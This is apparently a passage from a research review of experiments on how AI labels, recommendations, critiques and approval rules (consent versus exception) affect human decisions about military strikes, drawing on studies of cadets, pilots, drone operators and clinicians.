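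Participants in Danielson's experiments have only the description in the story. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested labels when participants could also see the target. Each of the 81 participants, all cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, acted as the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, acted by volunteers, and fired by moving a crosshair onto a person and clicking the mouse. The rule was to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

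In one series, someone comes out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman walks past a friendly soldier with a gun or a phone. The researchers showed the clips with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. They designed the labels to look like the output of Athena AI, an object-recognition product. The cadets knew that labels could be wrong.

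Labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves, perhaps because of the warning, and perhaps because people trust their own senses more than an unfamiliar tool. They add that the result may not hold in more complex and stressful situations.

The cadets' own judgment was not always reliable, though. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, the cadets decided correctly in about 93 percent of the clearer clips with a rifle but in only about 29 percent of those with a camera, which means they shot most of the people carrying cameras. A correct label could have helped most in those camera clips, but any help it gave was too small to show up in the results. However, the researchers estimated a single effect of labels for all the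 clips in a series, so if a label helped with cameras and did nothing for rifles, the estimate would have been about half the real effect on the camera clips.

For a clip that cadets would get right 70 percent of the time on average, the estimate is compatible with accuracy from about 61 to 78 percent when the labels are correct. In the series with the phone, cadets were right about 95 percent of the time, which left labels little room to help. The experiment rules out a very large effect of labels in these scenes, but not a smaller one that would matter over thousands of decisions.

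In the ship game by Patton and colleagues, players chose a wrongly highlighted ship 71 percent of the time. They could not tell from a single glance at the screen which ship was hunting them, so they had little evidence to weigh against the highlight. The cadets, by contrast, could see a person's hands and felt able to judge for themselves, even when the camera image was misleading. People's confidence in their own view, justified or not, seems to limit a label's influence.

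An officer with 40 nominations is in both positions during the same shift. For the 12 files with the video open, the officer is like a cadet and may overrule a label too readily as well as too rarely. The other 28 are closer to Danielson's farmhouse, because the officer knows almost nothing about them beyond "launcher" or a blank field. An experiment on targeting labels that shows every participant the video would therefore miss the cases in which a label probably has the most influence.

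## Experiments on approval by consent and approval by exception

When the officer leaves the 28 files unopened, the strikes they propose go ahead under approval by exception but not under approval by consent. Psychologists study this as a difference in *defaults*, the outcomes people get if they do nothing. Engineers have compared the two rules in simulations of airliners, drones and missile batteries.

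### The two rules on the screen

*Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense* (Markert, Knapp and Reynolds, 1996) describes a prototype display for THAAD, a U.S. Army system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The display offered both rules. In automatic mode the software launches interceptors by itself, while in semiautomatic mode the operator has to authorise every launch. The operator works from a queue that lists what each incoming missile threatens and how much time remains before the last chance to launch. Under consent, the operator has to authorise the launch within that time. The system's engineers rated the time remaining among the most important items, but a small group of soldiers put it among the least important when they had to respond to new intelligence.

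Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe approval by exception in a drone simulator. Up to 30 seconds before a drone arms or fires its weapon, a box appears beside its timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing. The operator can use the box to veto the action, but if the operator does nothing, the drone fires.

Researchers usually place the two rules on a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea machines:

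| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves (consent) |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts (exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the human |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human if it decides to |
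| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

Rating a system with a single number can be misleading, because the system may work at different levels for different tasks. The software that nominated the truck may be at level 5 for strikes but close to level 10 for detection if it discards weak detections without telling anyone.

### Three reasons to leave a default alone

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) tests three explanations for why people stick with defaults. People may accept the default because it takes less effort (*ease*), because it looks like a recommendation (*endorsement*), or because they treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss (*endowment*).

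Ease favours the strike under approval by exception, because letting it proceed takes no effort, while a justified veto takes the minutes needed to find out what is wrong. Under approval by consent, ease favours leaving the truck alone. Endorsement also favours the strike under exception, if the officer takes the default as a sign of what the command expects. The effect of endowment is less clear. The status quo before the strike is an undamaged truck, which should favour restraint. But if the screen lists the truck under "planned strikes", a veto removes a target from the plan, which the officer may feel as a loss.

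Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when they worked through endorsement or endowment, while ease made no detectable difference. If the same holds for targeting screens, the apparent authority of the default would matter more than the number of clicks. But checking a strike takes much longer than changing an organ-donor form, so effort may matter more to an officer than it did in most of those studies.

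### How strong defaults are

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. People chose an option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default than when they had to ask for it. Across all the data sets, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68). The effect varied greatly. It was significant in the expected direction in 46 data sets, not significant in ten and reversed in two. Checks for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones, found no sign that it had inflated the average, although such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

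Most of these comparisons cannot show which of the two defaults changed people's choices. In an online experiment on organ donation, 82 percent agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42 percent when it was not. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79 percent agreed. So most of the gap came from the default of not donating. An experiment on targeting would also need a group that must answer yes or no to every nomination. Without it, researchers could not tell whether approval by exception increases strikes or approval by consent reduces them.

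Researchers disagree about how much people are affected by *nudges*, changes in presentation that steer people without forbidding anything. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects in 2022 and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for unpublished failures, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They call the evidence on this group inconclusive, but they found evidence that nudges that only provide information have no average effect.

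Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. The correction for unpublished results assumes that true effects spread symmetrically around their average. Since few published effects are negative, this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. But perhaps most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, which would produce the same pattern without many unpublished failures. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations. In a neighbouring field, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues' *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (2026) corrects for unpublished failures and reaches a conclusion like Maier's.

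Neither average helps much in predicting what an officer will do, because the nudge studies mix reminders, labels and portion sizes in cafeterias. Evidence about when defaults work is more useful, and the most relevant condition is probably the time available to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments on donating money, in some of which participants had only two seconds to decide. Defaults had a clear effect on quick decisions and little or no effect when people had longer, even if participants did not know that their time was limited. Two earlier studies found that time made no difference, but their fastest decisions took about 20 seconds.

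On this evidence, a 90-second veto window for a single strike might be long enough to remove much of the default's effect. But an officer with several windows open has far less time for each. The officer also needs that time to find out whether the truck is a launcher, whereas the donors already knew whether they wanted to give away their money.

### Pilots who agreed to things they had not noticed

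Approval by consent protects people only if the person approving understands the proposal. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were worst at spotting faults in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and missed these most often when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

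An officer could make the same mistake when approving a strike. If approving the strike on the truck also diverts the drone that was watching a nearby road, the officer has consented to both but may have thought only about the truck.

### Drones under consent and exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had one person supervise up to four simulated drones. Approval by consent led to better performance than manual control or approval by exception. Cummings and Mitchell report that a follow-up study by Ruff's group found no such advantage.

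In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, 12 people each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three versions of the software left arming and firing to the operator, and the fourth used the veto boxes for approval by exception. Chat messages occasionally cancelled targets. Operators destroyed eight targets they should have spared, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. The exception group made more of these errors than the groups with the two intermediate versions, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias. But the group with the plainest display, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more than the intermediate groups, so overload alone could explain the errors. With three people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant.

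The case for approval by exception in this experiment is that drones spent the least time waiting for the operator's attention under it (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*). Across all versions, most of the waiting (63 percent in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one) happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Approval by consent can therefore delay a strike even when the operator has time to approve it. But a model in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates that lost awareness cuts the number of drones one person can handle by 36 percent even under exception.

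### Identifying aircraft, from manual to automatic

*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985), a study for the U.S. Army, tested a wider range of arrangements. The 24 participants, recruited from local schools and universities, had to shoot down hostile aircraft and spare friendly ones. The computer used four clues, such as altitude and radio frequency, each of which was right 60 percent of the time. Participants could also learn a clue the computer lacked, the side of the screen an aircraft came from, which was right 76 percent of the time.

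In the manual version, nothing got shot unless the participant selected it. In the override version, the computer labelled every aircraft, and those it called hostile were destroyed unless the participant reversed the label, which is approval by exception. In the screening version, the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three clues agreed, and marked the rest "unknown". Those stayed safe unless the participant chose to shoot, so screening combined exception for the clearer cases with a human decision for the doubtful ones. The researchers compared the versions on the third of aircraft for which the computer's clues split two against two. The figures give the share of best possible decisions, with the fully automatic result calculated in advance:

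| Version | New aircraft every 11 seconds | New aircraft every 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 75% | 61% |
| Screening | 72% | 71% |
| Override | 72% | 65% |
| Fully automatic | 50% | 50% |

At the slower pace, the three versions with a human did about equally well. At the faster pace, performance fell with manual and override but held steady with screening. Screening was clearly better than manual, but its advantage over override was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.074). Override was not reliably better than manual. It let participants veto any label but did not help them find the labels that most needed a veto.

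Screening looks good partly because the researchers compared the versions only on the aircraft that screening brings to people's attention. On the other aircraft, the computer's clues alone would have given the wrong answer about 27 percent of the time, and the comparison leaves out how often participants corrected those labels. A targeting system that sends officers only its doubtful cases has the same weakness, since a confident error would never reach them.

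### One hundred nominations an hour

Suppose nominations arrive at 100 an hour and the officer needs 90 seconds to check each, which allows 40 checks an hour. If the software labels 80 percent correctly and the officer's checks catch every error, the other 60 turn out like this:

| The 60 unchecked nominations | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 48 with correct labels | Wait, and may escape | Struck |
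| 12 with wrong labels | Wait, unharmed | Struck in error |

After three hours of approval by consent, 180 nominations are waiting. If the targets move, a long wait has the same effect as a rejection. Approval by exception leaves no backlog, but by then the officer has let 36 wrongful strikes through.

If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed launcher, the two rules tie when 80 percent of labels are correct, with 12 wrongful strikes under exception and 48 missed launchers under consent. Exception does better when 90 percent are correct (6 wrongful strikes against 54 missed launchers), and consent does better when 70 percent are (18 against 42). The same 80 percent threshold applies to approving a single strike. The calculation leaves out the duty to verify each target, which applies even when the average result is good.

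An hourly average can also make exception look safer than it is. Suppose only 20 nominations arrive in an hour, half of what the officer can check, but ten of them come at once. Under exception with a 90-second veto window, the officer checks one and the other nine strikes go ahead unchecked. Under consent, the same ten take 15 minutes to clear. Headquarters that adopt exception therefore need enough people to handle the busiest minute.

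### When seconds count

Approval by exception makes most sense against incoming missiles. If a missile will land in 40 seconds and the operator is busy with another, approval by consent means that nobody fires. Correctly intercepting a missile also kills no one on board. Chinnis and colleagues describe air defence as a high-stakes problem, with skies saturated with aircraft and very little time to react.

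The argument for approval by exception weakens when the software might mistake an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot batteries did with fatal results in 2003. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that Patriot operators in automatic mode have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, which is too little time to resolve a false target or query a doubtful identification. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that approval by exception may be unacceptable where mistakenly releasing a weapon would have very serious consequences, and that it is better suited to tasks such as reconnaissance. Operators are more likely to have only seconds to decide about a launcher preparing to fire than about a parked truck.

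Defenders of approval by exception can reply that approval by consent is no better under the same pressure. An officer who must clear 100 nominations an hour has 36 seconds for each, while a proper check takes 90, and so may approve most of them after reading only the label. If the officer checks 40 properly and approves the other 60 without a proper check, the same strikes go ahead as under exception, but the log records 100 human approvals, whereas exception at least makes it plain that nobody checked the 60.

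That is a reason to limit the flow of nominations, but a weak reason to drop consent. An officer under consent can still stop approving and let the queue grow. In the drone experiment, overloaded operators who concentrated on a few drones did better than those who tried to keep up with all four. If officers concentrate on a few nominations in the same way, the strikes they neglect are delayed under consent but go ahead under exception.

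### Bulk approval, ticked boxes and reasons for a veto

Smaller design choices can make approval by consent work much like approval by exception. If the officer opens 12 of 40 files and then approves all 40 nominations with one button, 28 strikes go ahead without the officer having read their files, although the system formally requires consent. Pre-ticked approval boxes have much the same effect. Requiring a separate yes or no for each nomination, with neither ticked, removes the default, but an officer in a hurry can still press yes 28 times without reading the files. Disabling the yes button until the officer has opened the file would make that harder, though the officer could still open a file without reading it.

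Asking for a written reason only when the officer rejects a target suggests that rejection needs defending. There may be no published experiment on this in targeting, but the time it takes is easy to estimate. If a reason takes 20 seconds and the officer rejects one nomination in five, the requirement reduces the 40 checks an hour by about two. Asking for a reason with every decision treats approval and rejection alike, but reduces the checks by about seven. A third option is to ask the officer, before each approval, for one detail that does not fit the label. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, a similar prompt to look for differences reduced anchoring. Asking for this detail would reduce the checks by about six an hour, and officers under pressure might soon type the same phrase every time.

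## Experiments comparing recommendations, plain information and critiques

A prompt for one detail that does not fit the label tries to repair a design in which the software proposes and the officer answers. Designers can also change the division of labour itself. For the truck under the trees, four arrangements are possible:

| Design | What the screen shows | What the officer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
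| Status display | The truck's length, its engine heat and its distance from a known launch site | Work out what it is and what to do |
| Recommendation | "Strike with aircraft 2" | Accept or reject |
| Critique | Nothing until the officer proposes a strike, then "clinic 60 metres away" | Propose first, then reconsider |
| Evidence for and against | One column of signs that it is a launcher, another of signs that it is a milk tanker | Weigh the columns |

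Researchers have mostly compared the first two, usually by giving some people information and others advice, and then making the software wrong.

### Status, advice and criticism

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them, using an aid that sometimes made mistakes. The aid gave either status information about an aircraft or a recommended identification. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, report that mistakes did more damage when they came as recommendations. The experiment counted an identification as a recommendation. By that standard, the label "launcher" on a targeting screen is a recommendation, even if the designer thinks of it as information.

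Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) compared three versions of a tool for rerouting flights around bad weather. In the simplest, planners sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the second, they could also set conditions and ask for a route that met them. In the third, the computer proposed a route of its own. When the computer handled a forecast badly, people who had seen its proposal were more likely to choose a poor route. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, cite the study as evidence that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee a better solution.

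Stephanie Guerlain had earlier worked on a critiquing system for hospital blood banks, where technologists identify patients' antibodies and a mistake can make a transfusion dangerous. The software followed the marks they made on the screen and warned them when a step looked wrong. In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues report that technologists who got these warnings made no errors on the cases the software could handle. On a case beyond its knowledge, they made fewer errors than a comparison group that used the software without warnings. The experiment shows that critiques are better than no help, but it did not compare them with recommendations.

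Aircraft icing is a harder test of status displays, because a pilot has little time and may not know the condition. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display, which recommended an action. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should prefer status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But their results also show that plain information can mislead people who have no good way to check it.

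### A ranked list with the wrong entry on top

The experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) comes closer to a target queue. Participants looked at a map of enemy units, friendly artillery and a headquarters, picked the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to attack it. Four versions of the aid showed different amounts:

| Version | What it displayed |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and similar facts |
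| Low decision support | All possible pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium decision support | The top three pairings |
| High decision support | The best pairing only |

When the aid was right, it improved accuracy, and shorter lists improved it more. Recommendations also cut the time people needed. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation but not with plain information.

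The low version matters most for ranked queues because it showed every option, and a wrong order still misled participants. It is limited evidence about the effect of order alone, because the information version differed from it in the facts displayed as well as in the ranking. The map also stayed in view, so participants with plain information could check distances themselves. This may be why information did no harm here, although it had misled Sarter and Schroeder's pilots.

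Rovira's group also varied how often the aid was right. Wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. People who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. Improving a targeting algorithm could therefore make each remaining error harder to catch, even as it makes errors less frequent.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer two explanations for why information and advice affect people differently. Someone with plain information still has to judge the value of each course of action, and that judgement can help them notice a mistake. Someone with a recommendation may also stop looking for options that the software left out. They conclude that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high level, but should automate lethal decisions only moderately.

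*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) reports a later experiment on the same task with 100 young adults, selected for two variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. The aid recommended one pairing, and a button showed the distances behind it. Participants had ten seconds for each decision. They were right about 83 percent of the time without the aid, 94 percent when every recommendation was correct and 89 percent when a fifth of the recommendations were wrong.

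If people did as well on the correct recommendations in the last condition as they did when all were correct, they must have been right only about 69 percent of the time when the recommendation was wrong, which is 14 or 15 percentage points worse than with no aid. The group that used the checking button more often lost less accuracy, though both groups could use it at any time.

These figures suggest a rule. A recommendation pays off on average if

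odds that it is right > harm when it is wrong ÷ help when it is right

Here wrong advice does about 15 points of harm and right advice about 11 points of good, so an aid that is right 58 percent of the time would break even if all mistakes count equally. If a mistake from following bad advice is four times as bad as one from missing good advice, the break-even point rises to about 85 percent, and the aid that is right 80 percent of the time does more harm than good. The true threshold is uncertain. People always worked unaided first, so practice may have inflated the help, and the harm grows as people come to trust the aid.

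*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a recent model in which people's dependence on an aid varies with its reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how well they understand the aid, and whether it only diagnoses or also advises. According to the paper, most research on the first three factors has used aids that only diagnose. Designers of software that recommends strikes therefore have less evidence to draw on.

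### Why the Navy's missile controllers got no ranking

The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight, for instance towards an air-defence battery that has just begun transmitting. The U.S. Navy expected that a single strike might involve 128 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain had to decide how much of the retargeting to automate, and they divided the job into two steps. The first, finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, follows fixed rules, but doing it by hand for 128 missiles would overwhelm a person. The second, choosing the best of those missiles, can depend on things the algorithm cannot take into account, such as a warning that another target is about to appear or the controller's knowledge that one missile's communications are failing.

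The researchers tested a ranking before building a system. Sixty-four engineering students, after about an hour and a half of training, each solved two problems on a printed grid of missiles and targets while a fellow student timed them. In one problem, circles next to the three possible missiles were shaded from white for a poor match to black for the best. For half of the students, the briefing for that problem included intelligence that the algorithm had not considered and that made its first choice wrong.

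The circles made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students made more errors when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, perhaps partly because those with a wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to take into account. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause, but conclude that the aid should be redesigned or dropped.

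For the next prototype, the designers chose to highly automate the search for candidate missiles but leave the choice among them entirely to the controller. The grid would show which missiles could reach the new target and how long the controller had to decide, without ranking the missiles. They described this as a conservative starting point and planned to reconsider adding recommendations after watching people use the system.

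The decision removed the advice, but the software still had a good deal of influence. If the database lists the wrong warhead for a missile, that missile's cell stays blank and the controller has no reason to consider it. A status display also depends on rules about what to show, and an error in those rules is harder to notice than a bad recommendation.

### Asking the computer for a plan

Software can also give advice only on request. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied this in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, using StrikeView, a program for matching missiles to missions. A planner could match them by hand or press a button for a computer-made plan. The computer's plan always met the fixed requirements for warhead and navigation equipment, but it was usually not the best available.

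Sixteen people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes for each of two plans. In one session, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes. The odds of using the button were twice as high in that session, but performance and working methods did not change significantly.

Boussemart and colleagues interpreted this as greater reliance on the automation under time pressure. But the new orders also required a second plan, so someone who pressed the button once per plan would press it twice. We cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right. Participants' comments are more informative. Several realised afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, and said they had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm. The best performer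 under pressure let the computer make a plan and then improved it by changing a pair of assignments.

When advice is available only on request, the people who need it most may therefore not ask for it under pressure. A targeting officer who has never practised using the request button will probably not start at the busiest point of a shift.

### Doctors with 90 seconds of information

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice adds anything to well-organised information when experts must decide quickly. They gave 35 clinicians, including surgeons and emergency physicians, 12 simulated cases of injured children based on real cases. For each one, participants heard a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

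Three cases had no AI. In three others, a display collected the child's vital signs and injuries as the report went on and marked anything abnormal. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. The researchers scripted the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong, always on borderline decisions.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, but this difference was not significant. The plausible range was 0.79 to 1.98, so information alone might have lowered the odds by about a fifth or nearly doubled them. The difference between information alone and information with recommendations was not significant either. Neither kind of support made people slower.

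The recommendations' advice may not have caused much of this gain. In a third of the decisions, participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared, so it could not have improved their answers. Answers that they settled before that point were right 64 percent of the time in the cases that would end with a recommendation, against 55 percent with information alone and 56 percent with no AI. Some of the gap arises because people who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the advice are not counted in this group. Differences between the cases might explain more, or participants may have taken more care when they expected a check.

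For clinicians who had already answered, the late recommendation worked much like a critique, and it is possible to count how often it changed their minds:

| First answer | Recommendation that followed | Changed the answer | Kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 15 | 51 |
| Correct | Wrong | 2 | 29 |

Advice given after people had answered seldom turned a correct answer into a wrong one, but it corrected fewer than one in four wrong answers. A good critic might likewise only sometimes change the decision of an officer who has already concluded that the truck is a launcher.

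### Evidence for and against each explanation

A critique responds to one proposal, so the officer's first idea stays at the centre of the discussion. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, in which the software helps people test several hypotheses by showing the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending an answer. An officer could open "launcher" and "milk tanker" and see which signs support or contradict each one. Because the software doesn't present a single number or label first, the officer has none to anchor on.

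*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. People who saw evidence on both sides decided more accurately and relied less on the AI, but were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a related online experiment on nutrition, in which participants who saw explanations without a recommendation learned more than those who had no AI. Participants who received a recommendation after making their own decision learned no more than those who had no AI. This matters for an officer who will review thousands of nominations, because a display that helps the officer learn may also improve later judgements.

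The trauma researchers also mocked up an early display that separated the information in favour of an intervention from the information against it. Several of the nine emergency physicians they interviewed preferred layouts that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time, and the final display followed that preference. The experiment therefore tested only that kind of display, so its weak result for information alone should not count against the two-column kind.

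The Navy's TADMUS prototype for air-defence crews had a module of this type decades earlier. It listed the evidence for and against an assessment of a radar track, along with the assumptions the assessment required. As with the prototype's priority list, the tests did not isolate the module's effect.

Showing the evidence in two columns can also mislead. An officer may count five signs against three without considering how strong each one is, and neither column includes the base rate. The software's list of hypotheses may also leave out the right one. If the only options for a truck carrying irrigation pipes are "launcher" and "milk tanker", the officer may choose whichever wrong answer fits better.

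### What a critic costs

A critiquing system takes time because the officer has to form a plan before the system can comment on it. In Everett's trial, physicians who made their own judgment first took about 15 percent longer per case, and a warning adds more time if the officer investigates it. But the officer has to read a critique only when the system issues one, whereas a recommendation has to be considered every time.

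People also ignore critiques, sometimes with good reason. Suppose an officer makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are sound. A critic that catches eight of the ten bad proposals and wrongly warns about nine of the good ones will produce 17 warnings, nine of them false. The officer soon learns that most warnings are false, even though the critic is fairly accurate. The better the officer's own judgement, the larger the share of warnings that are false. Officers may also be less willing to accept a warning once they have committed to a plan, just as Fogliato's radiologists were less willing to accept advice after judging first.

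Officers can also err by treating the absence of a warning as approval, which is the second form of automation bias. In the example, 83 proposals pass without a warning and two of them are bad, so an officer who does this will miss both.

Some critiques fail because the disagreement is not about facts. Twelve of the clinicians in the trauma experiment ignored the recommendations, and one participating surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". Others worried about legal trouble if they went against advice that the hospital had on record. The same worry could lead a commander to accept a poor critique or recommendation, because the software's advice would be logged.

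A critic cannot help an officer who has no plan to submit, such as one who cannot tell from the video whether the truck is a launcher. That officer would get more from a status display or from two columns of evidence. A critic also cannot help with the 28 nominations that nobody opens. Modern targeting cells handle so many targets that software usually makes the first proposal by nominating the truck, so a critic would have to work on later steps, such as choosing a weapon or estimating harm to civilians. In those steps the officer can still propose first, and software can check facts such as the distance to a clinic.

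Most of the experimental evidence for critics comes from blood banks, with some from flight planning. Crocoll and Coury, Rovira's group, Cummings and Guerlain, and Boussemart's group all simulated weapon decisions, but none of them compared a critic with other designs. The blood bank results may not apply to strikes, because antibody identification follows rules that software can check step by step, and a technologist can run another test before a transfusion. A critic could reliably check a distance or a no-strike list, but it is much more doubtful whether it could usefully criticise an officer's judgement that a truck is worth the lives of the people next to it.

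## Experiments with AI advice on whether to strike

In most of the weapon experiments on recommendations and critiques, the targets were known to be hostile and the software advised on how to attack them. A few researchers have tested advice on the earlier question of whether the people or aircraft on the screen are enemies and should be attacked. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, civilians changed most of the judgements that a machine contradicted, although its advice was random. In another, soldiers approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine than when it came from a person.

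### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 university students fly a simulated drone over 12 sites. At each site, students saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a wall, then agreed or disagreed. The student answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make the task feel serious, the researchers had shown students pictures of children and of drone strike damage, and had explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

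The robot disagreed half the time, regardless of the correct answer. The students' first answers were right 72 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58 percent of their answers, and accuracy on those sites fell to 54 percent. Accuracy across all 12 sites fell by only about nine points, because the robot agreed with them on the other half. In a second experiment, 423 American adults who did the task online reversed 67 percent of the answers that the robot contradicted. Their accuracy on those sites fell from 65 to 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

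Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants did not know that the advice was random and got no feedback that could have revealed it. A person who is right 72 percent of the time should defer to any adviser who is right more often. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but able to process such images, and the online participants rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If they believed that, switching made sense. The number of disagreements was only weak evidence that the advice was random. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would disagree with a typical student on about four of the 12 sites, and on six or more about one time in six. The participants' mistake was to assume that an unfamiliar machine was skilled before it had shown any skill.

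Students who adopted the robot's view did not become more confident in their answer. Their confidence averaged 49 out of 100 before the robot disagreed and 48 after they switched. Students who kept their answer had started at 66. An approval log would record only the final decisions, so a commander reading it could not tell which ones were made with confidence.

All participants had a machine as their adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether people yield to machines more readily than to colleagues.

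### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared advice from a human analyst with advice from an algorithm. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and had to say whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds an adviser then identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was the analyst or the algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

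Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as well tested raised that share by less than two percentage points. The human adviser changed more answers than the algorithm when both were described as well tested, but fewer when both were described as still in training. People may expect an untrained person to make mistakes but assume that even unfinished software has some competence.

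The "curve" in the title describes how switching varied with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using it. The estimated chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident.

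Switching answers after seeing the advice was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. It was also hard for participants to do worse by following it, since they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Whether people switched in the right cases is a better measure of their judgement than how often they switched. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of advice-driven changes that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

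### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide.

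The published rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators:

| Outcome in the easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
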